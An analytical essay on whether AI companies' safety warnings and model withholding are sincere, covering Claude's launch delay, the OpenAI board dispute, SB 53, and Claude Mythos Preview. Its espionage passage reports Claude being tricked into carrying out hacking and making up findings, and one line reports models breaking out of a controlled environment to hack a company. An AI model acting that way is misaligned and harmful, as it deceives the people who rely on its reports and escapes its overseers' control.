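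*Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Bai and colleagues, 2022), which Anthropic researchers published in April 2022, gives some independent support to the company's timeline. It describes a conversational assistant that they had trained and tested with hired workers, so Anthropic clearly had something like Claude by then. But a model that works in a laboratory may still make too many mistakes, cost too much to run or be too easy to misuse.

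Claude came out about ten to twelve months after Anthropic trained its first version. OpenAI spent six months on GPT-4 after its main training, which gives a rough idea of how long ordinary preparation took. If Anthropic needed the same six months, restraint could explain only about four to six months of the delay. A young company doing this for the first time might well have needed longer, so unreadiness could account for most or even all of the delay.

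In Claude's case, choosing to wait is hard to separate from being unready. Anthropic said it had put safety research ahead of deployment. If its staff spent 2022 studying Claude instead of preparing it for customers, Claude was unready because of that choice. A critic may therefore be right that Anthropic had no finished product without disproving its account.

The timing of the launch fits Anthropic's account that it didn't want to start a race, but it also fits a less flattering explanation, that the company wanted a competitor to prove there was a market first. Either motive would have been a reason to wait for somebody else to release a similar model. The best evidence would come from documents written before ChatGPT appeared. Minutes in which Anthropic's leaders turned down a launch that their engineers considered ready would support the company's account, while a long list of faults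 to fix would suggest that the model wasn't ready.

Whatever Anthropic's motive was, the delay did not prevent a race, because OpenAI released ChatGPT and other companies reacted to it. One lab can delay a race only until its nearest rival releases a model. Anyone at a rival lab who had seen Claude in private could also have felt the pressure Anthropic wanted to avoid creating.

Praise for the delay could make later delays less informative. Rosenstock warns that perverse incentives can change what a signal means. Once policy researchers have praised a company for holding back a model, an insincere lab has more to gain by doing the same. This is one reason Anthropic's withholding of Claude Mythos Preview in 2026 was harder to interpret than its first delay.

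### Altman's objection and the board dispute

Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, objected to *Decoding Intentions* soon after it appeared. The New York Times' *Before Altman's Ouster, OpenAI's Board Was Divided and Feuding* (2023) describes an email in which he told colleagues he had reprimanded Toner. He complained that the report seemed to criticise OpenAI's safety efforts while praising Anthropic's. He considered this dangerous to the company, especially while the US Federal Trade Commission was investigating its use of data. "Any amount of criticism from a board member carries a lot of weight," he wrote. Toner defended the report as an academic analysis of how hard it is for the public to understand AI developers' intentions.

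Senior leaders at OpenAI, including Sutskever, then discussed whether to remove Toner from the board. Sutskever later testified that he had at one point supported removing her and had found it strange for a director to publish such a thing. Yet a few weeks later, on 17 November 2023, he joined her and two other directors in firing Altman, who they said had not been "consistently candid" with them. Nearly all of OpenAI's employees threatened to leave, and Altman was back within five days.

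The report did not cause the firing by itself. In a 2024 interview quoted in *Former OpenAI board member reveals why Sam Altman was fired* (Hetzner, 2024), Toner said that Altman had lied to other directors to get her off the board after the report came out, but that the directors were already seriously discussing whether to fire him. She also said that the board had learned of ChatGPT's launch from Twitter. In video testimony at the 2026 trial of Elon Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI, she said that one starting point had been Sutskever telling her about his own concerns (Fortune, 2026). Soon after the dispute, she had denied that the directors wanted to slow down OpenAI's work (Fortune, 2023). Toner had lost her seat in the dispute and had an interest in defending her actions. OpenAI did not respond to Hetzner's request for comment.

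Altman's email shows that he thought an unfavourable comparison with Anthropic could hurt OpenAI. Most accusations of publicity-seeking assume that a reputation for safety benefits a lab, and the email supports that assumption. But he may have been thinking mainly of regulators, and almost any chief executive would be annoyed if a director publicly praised a competitor. The email doesn't show that OpenAI had ever chosen how to release a model in order to protect its reputation.

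Gwern (2023), a pseudonymous writer on AI, thought the report was only a pretext for expelling Toner. On this account, the directors had been unable to agree on new members, and removing her would have given Altman a temporary majority with which to appoint people who agreed with him. The Decoder's *Sam Altman's short-lived ouster from OpenAI was boardroom power struggle* summarises reporting by The New Yorker that gives this some support. In it, an unnamed source described Altman as playing directors off against one another to force her out. If Gwern is right, the episode is weaker evidence that Altman cared how people read OpenAI's motives, though the pretext would still have had to sound serious to the people who heard it.

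Toner's own motives may also have been mixed. She had previously worked at Open Philanthropy, a grant-making organisation whose co-founder Holden Karnofsky is married to Daniela Amodei, a co-founder of Anthropic. That connection might have made her more sympathetic to Anthropic, though it doesn't make the report's argument wrong. As a director of OpenAI, she also had reasons to avoid embarrassing the company.

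Another of the board's complaints bears more directly on whether outsiders can trust a lab's safety claims. *The Fall and Rise of Sam Altman*, which summarises an excerpt from a book by the Wall Street Journal reporter Keach Hagey, recounts that in the winter of 2022 Altman told the board that a safety committee run jointly with Microsoft had approved three somewhat controversial enhancements to GPT-4. Toner later found that it had approved only one. If this account is accurate, even the directors, who had far more access than any outside researcher, could not rely on what they heard about safety reviews. Toner and her fellow director Tasha McCauley later argued in The Economist that self-governance "cannot reliably withstand the pressure of profit incentives".

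### A neutral board for early access

Bommasani and colleagues had already suggested in 2021 that a neutral board, rather than the labs, should choose who gets early access to a new model. The group of more than 100 researchers, based at Stanford University, studied what they called foundation models, which are trained on broad data and can be adapted to many tasks.

The proposal builds on their distinction between research on a model and its deployment to the public. A lab may have good reasons not to deploy a model that outsiders still need to study. But someone has to choose those outsiders, and a lab that does so itself invites suspicion of favouritism. It could pick researchers likely to praise the model, leave out its critics, or give important customers access as a reward and describe this as a safety measure. OpenAI drew a complaint of this kind in 2019 when it showed the full GPT-2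 to journalists before researchers.

A neutral board would remove much of that suspicion if the lab had no say in its choices. It would also make independent tests more convincing, because testers who did not depend on the lab's goodwill could publish unfavourable results without fear of losing access. This matters to academics in particular, and the researchers who proposed the board would have benefited themselves.

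The board would not show why a lab had withheld a model. A company that wanted headlines or lacked chips could still announce that its model was dangerous and hand the board the list of applicants. The board also would not have helped anyone interpret Claude's delay unless Anthropic had told it in 2022 that the model existed. To test claims about such delays, the board would need the power to inspect unreleased models and record whether they were ready, which is a much larger job than choosing who gets access. Somebody would also have to fund the board, and if the labs did, critics would soon question its neutrality.

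## Charges of self-importance and regulatory capture against Anthropic in 2025

By 2025 Anthropic was selling Claude to the public and its revenue was growing rapidly, so critics criticized its warnings rather than a decision to withhold a model. Some accused the company of self-importance, and others of frightening governments into passing rules that would hurt its competitors. Critics repeated both charges in 2026, when Anthropic withheld Claude Mythos Preview.

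### LeCun on Amodei's character

In 2025 a Threads user asked Yann LeCun, then Meta's chief AI scientist, whether Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, was a "doomer" or someone who hypes AI, or both. LeCun replied that Amodei was a doomer who kept working on AGI anyway. His explanation, as quoted by The Decoder, was that Amodei was either "intellectually dishonest and/or morally corrupt" or had a "huge superiority complex" and believed that "only he is enlightened enough to have access to AI". LeCun also called him "deluded about the dangers and power of current AI systems".

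If Amodei is deluded about the dangers, he believes his own warnings, so this last remark fits a superiority complex much better than dishonesty. LeCun left out another explanation, which is that a person could think AI is dangerous, expect others to build it regardless, and want a careful company to be among the leaders. That view doesn't require vanity, only confidence that one's own company will be more careful than its rivals.

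The charge that Amodei wanted to keep AI from ordinary people is hard to reconcile with Anthropic selling it to them. The charge fits his view of open-weight models (those whose weights anyone can download) somewhat better. Axios' *OpenAI and Anthropic unite against open models* (2026) summarises his objection that developers lose control of a model once its weights are released. That is true, but keeping weights private also leaves control with developers, including the one Amodei runs.

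In August 2026, the investor Gavin Baker offered more striking evidence for the charge, but it was hearsay. He said people he trusted had told him that Amodei had said Anthropic "might be the only private company in the world at some point". *David Sacks says Anthropic’s Dario Amodei wants a ‘DMV for AI’* (Kahn, 2026) reports that Anthropic's communications chief called this "complete and utter nonsense". Amodei did not address the quotation directly, but wrote that believing AI concentrates economic power is very different from believing that only one or a few companies will exist.

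### Clark's essay and Sacks's accusation

On 13 October 2025 Jack Clark, Anthropic's head of policy, published *Technological Optimism and Appropriate Fear*, a talk he had given at a conference in Berkeley. Clark (2025) compared the public to a child who sees shapes in a dark bedroom. The child turns on the light and finds a pile of clothes, but people who look closely at AI find "a real and mysterious creature, not a simple and predictable machine". Clark wrote that he was "deeply afraid". He pointed to signs that Anthropic's newest model sometimes behaved as though it knew it was a tool, and said he could see a path to AI systems designing their successors.

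Clark also recalled walking around OpenAI's office with Amodei in the days of GPT-2, when the path to transformative AI seemed clear to them and they were "a little frightened". Both men had signed the GPT-2 announcement. Clark was remembering this years later and had an interest in seeming far-sighted, but his account supports the critics who thought in 2019 that belief in a coming leap in AI motivated OpenAI's caution, and counts against those who thought the fear was an act.

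The next day David Sacks, a venture capitalist who was then the White House's "AI czar", replied on X that Anthropic was "running a sophisticated regulatory capture strategy based on fear-mongering" (Pietsch, 2025, *Anthropic Is Running a Strategy Based on Fear-Mongering*). He also called it "principally responsible for the state regulatory frenzy that is damaging the startup ecosystem". Lee (2025), in *Anthropic’s AI Principles Make It a White House Target*, describes the post as sharpening a frustration that had been building for months.

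A cynic could read one passage in Clark's essay as a plan to exploit fear, which would support Sacks. Clark expected some kind of crisis, and wrote that a public crisis "gives policymakers air cover for more ambitious things". But the essay doesn't propose licensing AI developers or restricting Anthropic's competitors. Clark urged the public to force AI companies, including his own, to share data on jobs, mental health, child safety, and AI systems that pursue the wrong goals.

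Clark called the attack "perplexing" and said Anthropic was "extremely lined up" with the administration in many areas, according to The Decoder. A week later, Amodei (2025) responded at greater length in *A statement from Dario Amodei on Anthropic's commitment to American AI leadership*. He listed the company's government contracts, including one with the Department of War for up to two years and $200 million, and its praise for President Trump's AI Action Plan. He also argued that harming start-ups would make no sense because tens of thousands of them worked with Anthropic.

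### The espionage report

On 13 November 2025 Anthropic published *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign*, an account of hackers using Claude to break into organisations' computers. Anthropic attributed the operation to a group sponsored by the Chinese state, which it named GTG-1002. The group had targeted about 30 organisations, including technology companies, financial institutions and government agencies, and Anthropic confirmed a handful of successful break-ins. The hackers had told Claude that they worked for cybersecurity firms and were testing defences, and had divided the operation into small tasks that looked harmless separately.

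Anthropic estimated that Claude did 80 to 90% of the tactical work by itself, while people chose the targets and approved the most important steps. It believed this was the first documented cyberattack "largely executed without human intervention at scale". It admitted that Claude often overstated its findings and sometimes made them up, for example by claiming to have passwords that did not work.

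Jacob Klein, who led Anthropic's threat intelligence team, was more modest in an interview for CyberScoop's *China’s ‘autonomous’ AI-powered hacking campaign still required a ton of human work*. He said people had built the software that directed Claude, and that this was the hardest part of the system. The 80 to 90% figure appears to leave out that work. Klein thought the operation would have needed a team of about ten without Claude, but said it was "not fully automatic or fully agentic". The press also exaggerated, as it had with GPT-2. CyberScoop wrote that Anthropic claimed the hackers had breached at least 30 organisations, when Anthropic had said only that they targeted about 30.

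Democratic US senator Chris Murphy responded to the report by calling for tougher AI regulation. LeCun then told him, in effect, that he had been tricked. The Decoder's *LeCun accuses Anthropic of exploiting AI cyberattack fears for regulatory capture* reports his claim that companies like Anthropic used questionable studies to scare people into supporting rules that would shut out open-source competitors.

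Anthropic's espionage report gave Murphy a new example for an opinion he already held. Five months earlier, he had called it a "fraud" to say that regulation would make the US lose an AI race with China, and blamed companies that wanted profits (Axios, 2025).

The incident was also an awkward example to use against open models, because the hackers had used a closed one. Anthropic had to admit that its safeguards had failed to stop them at first. But it had noticed the hackers and banned their accounts, which nobody can do to people running an open model on their own computers. Both sides could therefore cite the incident, and it is hard to tell from it what Anthropic was trying to achieve.

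### What security researchers could check

Many security researchers objected that they couldn't check Anthropic's account because the company had published no indicators of compromise, such as the addresses of the attackers' computers or traces of their tools. Investigators usually publish these when they describe a break-in, and *An AI lab says Chinese-backed bots are running cyber espionage attacks* explains that other organisations can use them to find out whether the same attackers have broken into their systems.

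Kevin Beaumont, a British security researcher, said that the report contained nothing defenders could act on, and that the hackers used standard methods that existing products could detect. Daniel Card, another researcher, called it "a marketing stunt", according to heise online's *Autonomous AI Cyberattack*. A consultant quoted by The Stack summed it up as "90% Flex 10% Value". Jen Easterly, a former head of the US government's cybersecurity agency, gave Anthropic credit for disclosing the attack, but pointed out that nobody outside the company knew which tasks AI had really sped up or how often people had to step in.

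Klein answered that Anthropic had shared the indicators with technology firms, research labs and others under information-sharing agreements, but hadn't wanted to make them public. This is plausible, since companies do share such information privately. But Anthropic said it was publishing the case to help industry, government and researchers strengthen their defences, and most of them had no such agreement. The missing evidence is a good reason to doubt how much Claude did. It is a weaker reason to think Anthropic wrote the report for publicity, because a company may also withhold details to protect an investigation or the victims of an attack.

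Klein based the attribution to China partly on similarities to earlier Chinese operations and on the choice of targets. The hackers also mostly worked from nine to six, took weekends off and seemed to stop for a Chinese holiday. Tiffany Saade, an AI researcher at Cisco, found it odd that Chinese state hackers would use an American company's closely watched model when they could have built their own system. She suggested they wanted Anthropic to notice them.

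No other organisation seems to have published its own evidence of the campaign since. The German research institute Fraunhofer FKIE lists GTG-1002 in Malpedia, its catalogue of malware and hacking groups, but the entry is based on Anthropic's report. The general claim that AI can do much of a hacker's work has better support. Earlier in 2025, researchers at New York University automated large parts of a ransomware attack with a similar system built on ChatGPT. In July 2026, OpenAI's models broke out of a controlled environment and hacked the AI company Hugging Face. Neither event confirms what Anthropic said happened in September 2025, and the models of 2026 were more capable than those of 2025.

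### The rules Anthropic supported

The accusation of regulatory capture is easier to test than the accusation about Amodei's character, because Anthropic took public positions on particular rules.

| Proposal | Anthropic's position | Whom it would affect | Small and open developers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ten-year ban on state AI laws (2025) | Opposed | All developers, by sparing them state rules | No special treatment |
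| SB 53, a California law (2025) | Supported | The largest developers, including Anthropic | Exempts companies with revenue below $500 million, but not open models as such |
| Limits on selling advanced chips to China | Supported | Chinese developers and US chip makers | Chinese makers of open models would suffer |
| Compulsory safety testing (2026) | Supported | Developers of sufficiently capable models, including Anthropic | Leaves out less capable models, but covers open ones |
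| Ban on open-weight models | Denies ever supporting one | Developers and users of open models | Open developers would suffer most |

SB 53 is the rule most relevant to Sacks's accusation, because he blamed Anthropic for state regulation. It requires the largest developers to publish their safety procedures and protects whistleblowers. Anthropic (2025) endorsed it on 8 September but said it would prefer a federal law. Amodei wrote that the company had proposed an early version of the bill's exemption for smaller firms.

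Anthropic was hardly "principally responsible" for SB 53. According to the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 53* (2025), state senator Scott Wiener sponsored a stricter bill in 2024, Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it and convened experts to work out a better approach, and Wiener then sponsored SB 53. Anthropic was also not alone in opposing the ban on state laws, which the US Senate rejected 99 to 1.

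The exemption for companies with revenue below $500 million contradicts the claim that this law hurts start-ups, but it is weaker evidence of Anthropic's good intentions. Most exempt companies are not serious competitors to Anthropic, and Amodei described start-ups as some of its most important customers. Even a company that wanted to burden its rivals would have little reason to burden its customers.

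The law could still favour Anthropic over a medium-sized competitor. Suppose complying costs any large developer $5 million a year. Anthropic, whose revenue was running at $7 billion a year in October 2025, would spend about 0.07% of its revenue. A competitor with revenue of $600 million would spend 0.83%, nearly 12 times the share. A competitor with revenue of $400 million would spend nothing.

Anthropic also had less to change under SB 53 than a developer that had done no safety work, so supporting the bill cost it little. According to a California State Senate press release, the bill turned the voluntary commitments of companies including Anthropic into law to create "a level playing field". In December 2025 Anthropic became the first major AI company to publish its plan for complying, according to Bloomberg's *Anthropic Reveals California AI Safety Law Compliance Plan* (2025). A company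 that had already paid for safety work would want its rivals to pay for it too, whether it was worried about AI or about its market share.

### Telling capture from worry

Anthropic's conduct doesn't fit the charge of regulatory capture well. A company seeking capture would probably resist exemptions, want even weak open models restricted, and oppose any rule that went beyond its own current practice. Anthropic wanted more detailed testing requirements than SB 53 contained, as Maginative's *Anthropic backs California’s New AI safety Bill, SB 53* reports. Villpress' *Anthropic endorses California’s AI safety bill, SB 53* also names two major technology groups that lobbied against the bill, whereas one would expect the big companies' trade groups to welcome a bill that favored them.

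The case for regulatory capture is stronger on open-weight models. In July 2026, after the Chinese company Moonshot AI released a powerful open-weight model called Kimi K3, dozens of technology companies signed a letter urging Washington not to restrict such models. OpenAI signed, but Anthropic did not. Shepard and Eastland report in *Anthropic's Dario Amodei rejects open model ban but calls for testing* that Sacks and others took this as a sign that Anthropic was lobbying to hold back Chinese competitors. Amodei replied that he disagreed with the letter's claim that open weights make safeguards easier to develop.

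Amodei also called models without dangerous capabilities "a public good" and conceded that a US ban on Chinese models would protect American companies from competition. "That has never been my goal," he wrote, according to The Decoder's *Anthropic CEO Amodei doubles down on open-weight risk stance*. He instead wanted safety tests for "all sufficiently capable models, open and closed", according to Anthropic's published statement of his position.

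The same test could still be much harder for an open model to pass, because people who download a model can remove its safeguards. Amodei would say that this is why open models are riskier. A sincere company and a self-interested one could therefore propose the same test. Anthropic's motives would be easier to judge from details such as who runs the tests, whether small developers can afford them, and whether Anthropic would accept a threshold that covered its own model but not a competitor's.

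OpenAI also sells closed models and would gain from many of the same rules, but it says much less about risk and regulation. Ars Technica's *How Anthropic may have talked itself into an AI export ban* (2026) reports a Financial Times count of the two companies' public statements, in which about 5 of every 1,000 words from Anthropic and Amodei in 2026 concerned risk, regulation or restrictions, against 0.6 from OpenAI and Sam Altman. Their shared commercial interest can't by itself explain such a large difference. Anthropic may believe more strongly in the danger, or it may have decided to sell itself as the careful company. Critics say its statements helped bring about the US government's ban on foreign access to its newest models in June 2026. Even if they are right, that unwelcome result doesn't show what Anthropic had hoped for.

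Even a rule that favours large companies can be worth having. Kahn pointed out that big restaurant chains probably comply with food safety rules more easily than small restaurants do, yet San Francisco still has more than 3,000 restaurants and their customers are safer.

### What the accusers stood to gain

LeCun was a vice president of Meta and its chief AI scientist, according to Tech Policy Press's transcript of a Senate hearing on AI. Meta had published the weights of its main models and had a lot to lose from restrictions on them. By November 2025 he was reportedly preparing to leave. He then founded AMI Labs, a start-up betting against the large language models Anthropic sells, according to The Next Web's *The ‘godfather of AI’ called xAI a failure*.

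He had also made the charge long before the espionage report. Tech Newsday's *Meta’s chief AI scientist says fear-mongering could do more harm than good* recounts his earlier accusation that Altman, Amodei and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind were attempting regulatory capture. This makes it less likely that he invented the argument in response to the report, but it also suggests that the report's weaknesses were not what convinced him. He has long thought that language models are far less capable than their makers believe, so he had reason to doubt the warnings before he read any report.

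LeCun has faced the same kind of accusation himself. Gizmodo's *Meta’s AI guy* treated his claim that AI was not yet very impressive as a strategy for keeping regulators away from Meta.

Sacks had an official reason to oppose Anthropic, since he was promoting the policy of an administration that wanted fewer state rules. As a venture capitalist, he also belonged to an industry that profits when start-ups face fewer costs. He repeated the charge in August 2026, after leaving his post, so defending the administration was probably not his only reason. By then he was arguing that a federal AI agency, which he called "a DMV for AI" after the offices that license American drivers, would make companies queue for approval of new models and handicap the US against China. If he is right about the queues, Anthropic would also have to wait for approval of its own models.

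## Claude Mythos Preview in April 2026: caution, marketing or self-delusion

On 7 April 2026 Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview and said it did not plan to release the model to the public. Mythos Preview was a general-purpose model like earlier versions of Claude, but unusually good at attacking software. Anthropic wrote in the announcement, *Project Glasswing* (2026), that AI models could now surpass "all but the most skilled humans" at finding and exploiting flaws. The company expected this ability to spread soon, possibly to people who would not use it safely, and it wanted the owners of important software to fix their products first.

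Anthropic said Mythos had found thousands of serious flaws within a few weeks. It described three examples that software maintainers had already fixed. The first had been in OpenBSD, an operating system known for its security, for 27 years and let an attacker remotely crash any machine running it. The second had been in the video software FFmpeg for 16 years, in a line of code that automated testing tools had run five million times without detecting it. The third was a chain of flaws in the core of Linux that let an ordinary user take complete control of a machine.

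Anthropic published cryptographic hashes of the details of many flaws that nobody had fixed yet. A hash is a short code computed from a document, and it changes if even one letter of the document changes. When Anthropic later reveals a flaw, anyone can recompute the hash and confirm that the company had written the same description by April. The hashes make it hard to invent discoveries afterwards, but they don't show how much people helped the model or how many of its other reports were wrong.

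Anthropic was less careful with its summary. It first claimed to have found thousands of serious flaws, "including some in every major operating system and web browser". Further down it claimed thousands "in every major operating system and every major web browser", which is easy to read as thousands in each. Many people repeated the stronger version. Some of the exaggeration came from the company's own text, whereas journalists had supplied most of it with GPT-2.

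Anthropic offered up to $100 million in usage credits through Project Glasswing, the programme that gave selected organisations access to Mythos. It also donated $4 million to open-source security groups. After the preview period, participants would pay $25 per million tokens (fragments of words) that the model read and $125 per million that it wrote. At those prices, having Mythos read 10 million tokens of code and write 1 million tokens about it would cost $375.

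Anthropic eventually wanted to let all its customers use models as capable as Mythos. It first needed safeguards that could detect and block the most dangerous outputs, and it planned to try them on a less risky model. It didn't say how well the safeguards would have to work, the same gap OpenAI had left with GPT-2.

### How many organisations had access

Reports disagree about the number of participants, mostly because they count different groups. Anthropic named 12 launch partners, including itself. The other 11 were Amazon Web Services, Apple, Broadcom, Cisco, CrowdStrike, Google, JPMorganChase, the Linux Foundation, Microsoft, Nvidia and Palo Alto Networks. Anthropic also gave access to "over 40 additional organizations" that build or maintain critical software, so a little over 50 outside organisations could use the model in April.

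Platformer's *Why Anthropic’s new model has cybersecurity experts rattled* puts the total at "more than 40" organisations, apparently because it counts the launch partners as part of the larger group. An essay by Bruce Schneier and David Lie gives a closer figure of roughly 50. In June Anthropic added about 150 organisations in more than 15 countries, according to Blockchain.News' *Claude Mythos Preview expands to 150 orgs* (2026), which brought the total to about 200.

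### Two charges that don't fit together

Scientific American's *What is Mythos, Anthropic’s unreleased AI model* reports that security experts agreed the model's capabilities mattered but did not all accept the most alarming claims. Some prominent critics also suggested why Anthropic had made those claims.

Yann LeCun wrote on X, "Mythos drama = BS from self-delusion," according to telecomlive's *Meta’s most-popular former employee and father of AI Yann LeCun*. He was replying to a post by the security company AISLE, which claimed that smaller and cheaper models could reproduce much of the analysis Anthropic had showcased. If AISLE was right, Anthropic overrated how special Mythos was, but it could have done so through either delusion or dishonesty. By calling it self-delusion, LeCun accepted that Anthropic believed its own warning.

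In Core Memory's podcast episode *The Great Reset At OpenAI* (2026), released on 21 April, OpenAI's Sam Altman described Anthropic's presentation of Mythos as "fear-based marketing", though he conceded that some of the safety concerns were legitimate.

His concession weakens the charge considerably, since Anthropic could have withheld Mythos because of those concerns and also profited from the fear. OpenAI had also just announced that it would keep its own cybersecurity model, GPT-5.4-Cyber, from the general public, so either it shared some of Anthropic's worry or it was using the same kind of marketing.

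Both men had founded competing companies, and Altman had already objected in 2023 when *Decoding Intentions* praised Anthropic, so neither was neutral. But we can't tell from their interests which of their two explanations is right, if either is.

### The comparison with GPT-2

Many people were reminded of OpenAI's 2019 claim about GPT-2. A reader of Schneier's blog called the claim that Mythos was too dangerous to release "pure marketing hype" and said OpenAI's earlier claim was "nearly identical".

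Dario Amodei and Jack Clark took part in both decisions. Depending on whether someone thinks the first was a stunt or sincere, they can see the second as part of a habit or as a sign of a worry that the two men had held for seven years.

Anthropic had much better evidence of danger in 2026 than OpenAI had for GPT-2. OpenAI had no actual case of harm to show. Anthropic could name flaws in particular programs and say that their maintainers had fixed them. It had also let many of its partners use the model for several weeks before the announcement.

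Anthropic's motives were harder to read than OpenAI's had been with GPT-2, because Anthropic had a large business. By April 2026 its sales were running at more than $30 billion a year, and it had investors and large customers to impress. Anthropic's warning looks better founded than OpenAI's, but critics also have more reason to ask what the company stood to gain.

### What the sceptics objected to

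Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist and long-standing critic of large language models, published two posts that differ in tone. *What should we take from Anthropic's (possibly) terrifying new report on Mythos?*, which appears to be the earlier one, credited the company with "some admirable restraint", though Marcus already suspected that the model was "probably not as bad as they say". The day after the announcement, he wrote in *Three reasons to think that the Claude Mythos announcement from Anthropic was overblown*: "To a certain degree, I feel that we were played."

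Marcus's first reason was that Mythos had an easier job in testing than a real attacker would have. The testers had turned off sandboxing, a protection that confines a program so that a flaw in it can't harm the rest of the computer. He also argued that models with public weights could already do a fair amount of what Mythos did, at least in a simplified test. He added that Mythos was only incrementally better than other recent models.

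All of this concerns how dangerous the model was, but "played" implies that Anthropic knew the danger was smaller than it let people think. Marcus offers no evidence of that. Some of the alarm he objected to also came from Thomas Friedman, not Anthropic. Friedman, a New York Times columnist, worried about children accidentally blowing up the power grid.

Heidy Khlaaf, the chief AI scientist at the AI Now Institute, made a narrower criticism that is harder to answer. According to the institute's summary of an article in The Observer, she pointed out that Anthropic had provided no comparison with existing automated security tools and no false-positive rate, which is how often the model reports a flaw that isn't there.

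Anthropic did give one such comparison, saying that testing tools had run the faulty line in FFmpeg five million times without catching the bug Mythos found. But Anthropic chose that example, and a single success doesn't show how often Mythos finds bugs that other tools miss, or how often the reverse happens.

The false-positive rate matters because an expert has to check each report. Suppose a model finds 2,000 real flaws and each check takes an hour. With 500 false alarms, the checking takes 2,500 hours. With 20,000, it takes 22,000 hours, and the model would most benefit attackers and defenders who already employ many experts. Anthropic could have published the same list of successes in either case.

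Planet Earth and Beyond's *Claude Mythos Probably Isn't What You Think It Is* reports that the announcement's vague language and missing measurements led Khlaaf to ask whether Anthropic had designed it to attract investment without much scrutiny. Both are what one would expect from a company with that aim. But the partners could learn the false-positive rate by using the model for a week, and a large investor could ask for it in confidence, so omitting it mainly kept it from the public. Anthropic also might not have known the rate, since measuring it would mean checking thousands of reports by hand.

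Planet Earth and Beyond also points to the timing of the announcement, arguing that a frightening new model would distract from bad news. In the preceding weeks, customers had complained that Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool, was getting worse, and the company had accidentally leaked the tool's source code. Anthropic was also planning to go public by the end of the year. David Sacks, who had accused Anthropic of fear-mongering in 2025, again said that it had a history of "scare tactics".

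If partners had been using Mythos for several weeks, as Anthropic said, the company can't have invented it in response to that bad press. Anthropic could have chosen the date to distract from bad news or impress investors, but a fast-growing company usually has such motives, so the timing is weak evidence that it did. The evidence would be stronger if Anthropic had moved the announcement forward after the leak, but nobody has shown that this happened.

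### Whether Anthropic had the chips

The most concrete alternative to Anthropic's stated motive is that it lacked the computing power to offer Mythos widely. Some of the evidence comes from a draft Anthropic blog post about the model, which a misconfigured website exposed before the announcement. *Anthropic's server proble*, a short post by Victoria on a minor website, reports that the draft described Mythos as "very expensive for us to serve" and said Anthropic was trying to make it "much more efficient before any general release".

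Platformer quotes a different part of the leaked post, warning of a coming wave of models that would exploit flaws faster than defenders could respond. The draft therefore contained both a safety concern and a practical reason to wait, but Anthropic included only the safety concern in its 7 April announcement.

That omission is better evidence for the critics than anything about timing or tone, because it shows that Anthropic had another reason to delay and left it out when explaining the decision. The draft also helps Anthropic a little, because it shows that the company had not added the warning about hacking at the last minute to cover up a shortage. But Anthropic wrote the draft for publication, so it shows only what the company was considering telling the public.

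Other evidence confirms that chips were scarce. Victoria reports that in the week of the leak Anthropic limited its service at peak hours, and that developers paying up to $200 a month used up their allowance in under 90 minutes. Axios' *AI's compute wars* (2026), published five days before the announcement, describes labs needing the same chips to serve customers and to train new models. Anthropic was scheduling its training around peak hours to reduce costs. Amodei later told a conference that the company's growth had overwhelmed it and increased its need for computing power, according to a press report quoted by Parekh in *AI*. According to second-hand accounts, the Financial Times reported that scarce computing power delayed a wider release of Mythos.

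A chip shortage reduces the sales Anthropic gave up by holding Mythos back. Suppose a chip earns $12 an hour running Mythos and $10 running an older version of Claude. By not selling Mythos, Anthropic loses $12 an hour if the chip sits idle instead, but only $2 if the chip serves customers waiting for the older model.

A chip shortage would make the free credits more expensive to give away. When chips are idle, giving away an hour on one costs little more than the electricity. In a shortage, it costs the $10 that the older model would have earned, so $100 million in credits would mean giving up about $83 million in sales. If chips were scarce, withholding Mythos was therefore a weaker costly signal than it looks, and the credits were a stronger one.

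The credits were still a small gift from Anthropic, worth little more than a day's revenue at $30 billion a year, or about $82 million a day. Free trials are also a common way to win customers, and Anthropic had already announced what participants would pay afterwards.

Anthropic's choice of organisations is some evidence that security influenced who got access to Mythos, even if a shortage of chips limited how many did. It chose organisations that look after critical software, including open-source projects that are unlikely ever to become large customers. A company that cared only about revenue could have sold the limited access at a very high price to anyone willing to pay. Many customers with no interest in security would have wanted the model, since according to Anthropic it had the highest scores yet on several programming tests.

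Anthropic was also still restricting its models six months later. On 6 October 2026 it announced an expanded programme through which security professionals can apply for advanced cyber capabilities, with three levels of access and fewer automatic blocks on their requests. A shortage of chips can't explain why Anthropic still blocked hacking requests, because doing so saves hardly any computing power. But by then its competitors and the US government were restricting such models too, which may be part of why Anthropic kept its limits.

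A chip shortage doesn't by itself make the decision insincere, because Anthropic may have had two reasons, each strong enough to stop a general release. The choice of partners and the later restrictions suggest it might have withheld Mythos even with enough chips, but neither is strong evidence of what it would have done in April.

### Partners, rivals and embarrassing disclosures

Anthropic's defenders can point out that Google, Microsoft and Amazon joined the programme even though they develop competing AI models. They would have little reason to take part in a rival's publicity stunt.

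But they had good reasons to join even if they thought the warning exaggerated. They got free use of a competitor's best model and a chance to fix their own products. All three also sell access to Mythos through their cloud services, so they have a commercial interest in its success. One of Schneier's readers wondered whether membership would affect companies' share prices or insurance fees. If it does, a software company might join just to avoid being left out.

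The partners' participation is better evidence of what the model can do than of what they think of Anthropic. Several of them employ some of the best security teams in the world, and Anthropic would have taken a risk by greatly exaggerating the model's abilities when more than 50 organisations could find out. But the partners might not have complained in public, since one that embarrassed Anthropic could lose access to the next model.

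Anthropic also promised to report publicly within 90 days, by 6 July, on what it had learned and the flaws it could disclose. CSET would call this "tying hands", but it constrains the company only weakly, since Anthropic would write the report and decide what to put in it.

Another argument in Anthropic's favour is that it published a system card disclosing embarrassing behaviour by the model, since companies normally keep quiet about their products' faults. But Quanta Magazine's *Why do we tell ourselves scary stories about AI* (2026) argues that AI companies publish these documents voluntarily, and that a frightening story in one may be "the best advertising money can't buy".

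Quanta Magazine's example is a story from GPT-4's system card that the historian Yuval Noah Harari has retold to large audiences. OpenAI's version left out the prompts and interventions of the people running the test, so the model appeared to have acted far more independently than it did, and the public remembered it as cunning.

Some disclosures work as advertising. Admitting that a model gets around its restrictions makes it look dangerous but also clever, while admitting that it makes things up makes it look unreliable, which doesn't help sell it. Anthropic made admissions of the second kind in its 2025 espionage report. A false-positive rate for Mythos would have been another, but it is one of the figures Khlaaf found missing. The system card is therefore some evidence of honesty, but less than if Anthropic had been equally open about how often the model was wrong.

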